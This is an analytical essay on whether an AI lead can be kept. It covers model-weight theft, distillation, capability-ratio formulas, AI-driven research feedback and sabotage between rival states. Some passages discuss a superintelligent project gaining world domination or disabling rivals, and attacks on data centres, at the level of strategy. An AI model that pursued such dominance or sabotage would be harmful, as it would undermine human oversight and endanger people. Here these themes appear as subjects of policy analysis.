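### Stolen weights compared with stolen blueprints

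Stolen secrets would help a follower more in AI than they did with the atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, but the Soviets still had to make the plutonium. A follower that steals a model's weights can run the model as soon as it has suitable computers. The weights are also easy to carry. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive.

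A company can make its model weights harder to steal by limiting how fast data leaves the computers that hold them. At one megabyte a second, a terabyte would take nearly 12 days to copy, which would give the company more time to notice the theft. Mill owners had no similar way to limit what a visitor remembered, even if they built high walls.

A follower that stole a model's weights would still need a great many chips to serve millions of users, and it would not get the data and experiments behind the model from the weights. If it had only one stolen model, it would be like the Soviet computer industry after it chose to copy IBM, with a working product that was already getting old. But it could train the stolen model further and use it for its own research, whereas a copied IBM computer did little to help engineers design the next one.

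A follower may not need the leader's weights if it can learn the leader's methods. Egan writes that many people believe DeepSeek used OpenAI's know-how for R1, through distillation or casual conversations at Silicon Valley parties. Companies can't easily stop either one while they sell access to their models and employ thousands of people who know one another.

The leaders could close some of these routes. A company could prevent distillation by keeping its best model for its own use, but it would lose customers. It might also come to depend on fewer people. Bostrom pointed out that an AI project staffed largely by AI systems would have no unhappy employees for a rival to hire or bribe, whereas Britain had to rely on its spinners. So the claim that the old routes are open describes AI in 2026 fairly well, but it might not hold for a laboratory where machines do most of the research.

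### When a short lead matters

A lead of a few months matters more in some technologies than in others. The atomic bomb was close to a threshold technology, where most of the value comes from having it at all. The AI frontier has so far kept moving, so by the time a follower matches the leader's model, the leader has a better one.

On a moving frontier, the same lag can mean a small difference in ability or an enormous one:

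Capability ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

The doubling time is how long capability takes to double. These are the ratios for three lags and three rates of progress:

| Lag | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.3 | 2 | 16 |
| 12 months | 2 | 8 | 4,096 |
| 24 months | 4 | 64 | About 17 million |

If AI capability went from doubling every four months to doubling every month, a follower that stayed four months behind would fall from half the leader's capability to a sixteenth.

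The formula assumes that both sides improve at the same steady rate, with a constant lag. It also assumes that "twice as capable" is meaningful, which depends on how capability is measured. If capability is the length of task a model can complete, a ratio of 2 might mean two-hour tasks instead of one-hour tasks. Cunningham and colleagues instead define capability as e (about 2.7) raised to the power of a model's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which makes it almost nine million times as capable on their scale. They chose the scale for mathematical convenience, and nobody would expect the newer model to be worth nine million times as much. A capability ratio of 16 is similarly hard to translate into money or military strength.

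AI could also have thresholds along its frontier. Anthropic gives the example of its Mythos Preview model, which can find software flaws and combine them into an attack. With access to the model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Anthropic argues, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the flaws. A lead of a few months can matter a great deal here, because whoever is first can repair the flaws or exploit them. But the advantage shrinks as people install the repairs.

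For most technologies, being first has mattered less. The blog post *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives electricity as an example. Thomas Edison got rich, but the balance of power did not change, and every developed country now has electricity. If AI turns out to be similar, a lead of a few months will mostly affect which companies make money.

People who expect more from AI tend to have a stronger kind of lead in mind. Bostrom called it a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning one large enough to achieve complete world domination. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes instead of "robust military superiority", a lower bar. The United States arguably had military superiority in atomic weapons from 1945 to 1949 but could not dominate the Soviet Union, so military superiority may not be enough to make a lead permanent.

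### The case for leads that reinforce themselves

The most serious objection to the argument from history is that AI can do research on AI, whereas a loom could not design a better loom. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects AI systems to be able to do almost any remote job by about 2027. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, an unofficial digest of his 2024 essays, he thinks they would then speed up AI research enough to produce vastly superhuman systems about a year later. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that whoever leads at that point will have a decisive military advantage. He also wants the democracies to keep a healthy lead so that they have time to correct mistakes.

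Bostrom had worked through an example of how this could happen. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12. Its rival, which started six months later, doesn't reach that first point until month 15. The lag never exceeds six months, but for at least three months only the leader has a superintelligence, and the leader could use that time to disable its rival.

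A decisive advantage for one AI project depends on change being fast and on the rest of the world not intervening. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter that Katja Grace led in 2014, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast change could give one project such an advantage, especially if it took most people by surprise. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Even if a project with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times as productive, he said, it would account for only a modest share of the world's output. He also thought a government would be more likely to seize a hugely productive company than the company would be to seize the world. Grace added that until the AI does most of the work, most improvements come from elsewhere, so the rest of the world should be advancing at a similar pace.

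Egan bases her case for a lasting lead on computing power. The country with the most chips can train the best models, serve more users and run more of the experiments that lead to better methods. She thinks this will probably create "a self-reinforcing cycle" that makes it harder for others to catch up. But she warns that the American lead may be short-lived, because of smuggling, a lack of electricity for American data centres and Chinese investment of nearly $100 billion in chips through one state fund.

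Anthropic goes further, saying that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if they stop chip smuggling, the renting of chips abroad and distillation. It argues that more computing power lets a laboratory find better methods, and that AI systems will increasingly help build their successors. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies these policies would restrict, so it would benefit commercially from them. It also describes the export controls as incredibly successful while saying that Chinese models remain close behind, which it attributes to loopholes and theft.

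Its figure of 12 to 24 months can be checked roughly against a study it cites, which estimates that with tighter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much AI computing as China. If better methods reach both countries at the same time:

Lag = halving time × log₂(leader's computing ÷ follower's computing)

The halving time is how long better methods take to halve the computing needed for a given ability. With Egan's halving time of eight months and a ratio of 11, the lag is about 28 months if China's supply of computing doesn't grow. If that supply doubled every seven months, in line with the world's, China would need only about 13 months to reach the level the Americans had at the start. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year, which, on top of that growth, would cut the lag to about eight months.

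A lead of a year or more is plausible if the controls work as well as Anthropic hopes. But if the leader's computing power stays a constant multiple of its rival's, its lead in months stays constant too, and the lead grows only if the multiple grows. Anthropic expects it to grow, and cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. That comparison leaves out the computing power China rents, smuggles or buys legally.

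In July 2025, Egan expected the gap in ability to widen. DeepSeek's R1 had come out a little over four months after the model it matched, and the 2026 estimates put the best open or Chinese models about four to seven months behind. These figures measure different things, so the gap may have grown slightly or not at all, but they give little sign that it was already widening quickly.

### How strong the feedback is in 2026

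Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom work at the AI evaluation group METR, tried to calculate whether AI's contribution to its own research is strong enough to keep progress accelerating by itself. They ask what would happen if the number of researchers and the supply of computing stopped growing. In simplified form, progress would still accelerate if:

return to research × extra research effort per capability point × points gained from better methods > 1

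They use 1 for the return to research, because training methods have been improving about threefold a year and research inputs have been growing at about the same rate. They use 6.5 for the last term, which means that doubling the efficiency of the methods adds about 4.5 points to Epoch's index. The middle term then has to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point of capability must make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

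They have no good direct measurement of that term, so they estimate it roughly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on the speed of engineering work. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey for the Mythos Preview system card, published in April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent a point. The feedback is then about 0.6, where 1 is the threshold.

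Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because people tend to overrate how much a tool helps them. Technical workers in METR's own survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a true doubling would be only about 4 per cent a point. Engineers' time is also only one input to research, and researchers still have to wait for chips to run experiments.

However, 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the gains were probably larger towards the end. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points would have added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time,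 compared with 50 per cent for its 2025 models. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably below the threshold now but getting stronger, and they do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

Crossing the threshold would not by itself lengthen a lead measured in months. If two laboratories have the same staff and chips and follow the same path, but one is six months behind, it reaches every level six months after the other, however steep the path becomes. The ratio between their capabilities, however, shrinks over time if the feedback is below the threshold and grows if it is above. The table of doubling times shows how quickly a fixed lag could then become a very large gap in capability. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn that small differences in technical skill between companies or countries could turn into large differences in power.

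To get further ahead in months as well, the leader needs more inputs than the follower, which it might get by spending the extra revenue from its better model on chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this revenue loop is already operating for individual AI companies, though they expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the research loop. Chip controls strengthen the revenue loop more directly than the others, because a Chinese company can't freely spend extra revenue on Nvidia's best chips.

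Several things could weaken the feedback. AI systems may be good at the parts of research that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, but poor at choosing research questions. A leader could then advance quickly in coding and mathematics while gaining much less in medicine or war. Some improvements in training methods work only with very large amounts of computing power, so developers would have to wait for more data centres before using them. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

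### Sabotage by rivals

A follower that cannot catch up can try to hold the leader back. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state fearing a rival's superintelligence would try to cripple the project, starting with hacking and if necessary attacking its data centres. According to a summary, the paper *The Manhattan Trap* similarly warns that states may see a rival's advance as a threat to their existence and respond with military force.

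The Soviet Union spied on the American plutonium works but is not known to have tried to damage them. An AI project may be easier to disrupt, because it depends on a few very large data centres and on software that an intruder could corrupt from abroad. An attack could shorten the lead even if the follower learned nothing from the leader. The leader could also attack facilities to slow the follower, as the United States did when it bombed the uranium plant at Oranienburg to keep it from the Soviets. A leader with better hacking models might be able to do this more effectively.

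The threat of sabotage also depends on what the follower believes about leads. If a government expects to stay four months behind indefinitely in a technology like electricity, it has no good reason to risk a war over it. But a government that believes Aschenbrenner might think it has only months to act, even if he is wrong about what the leader could do.
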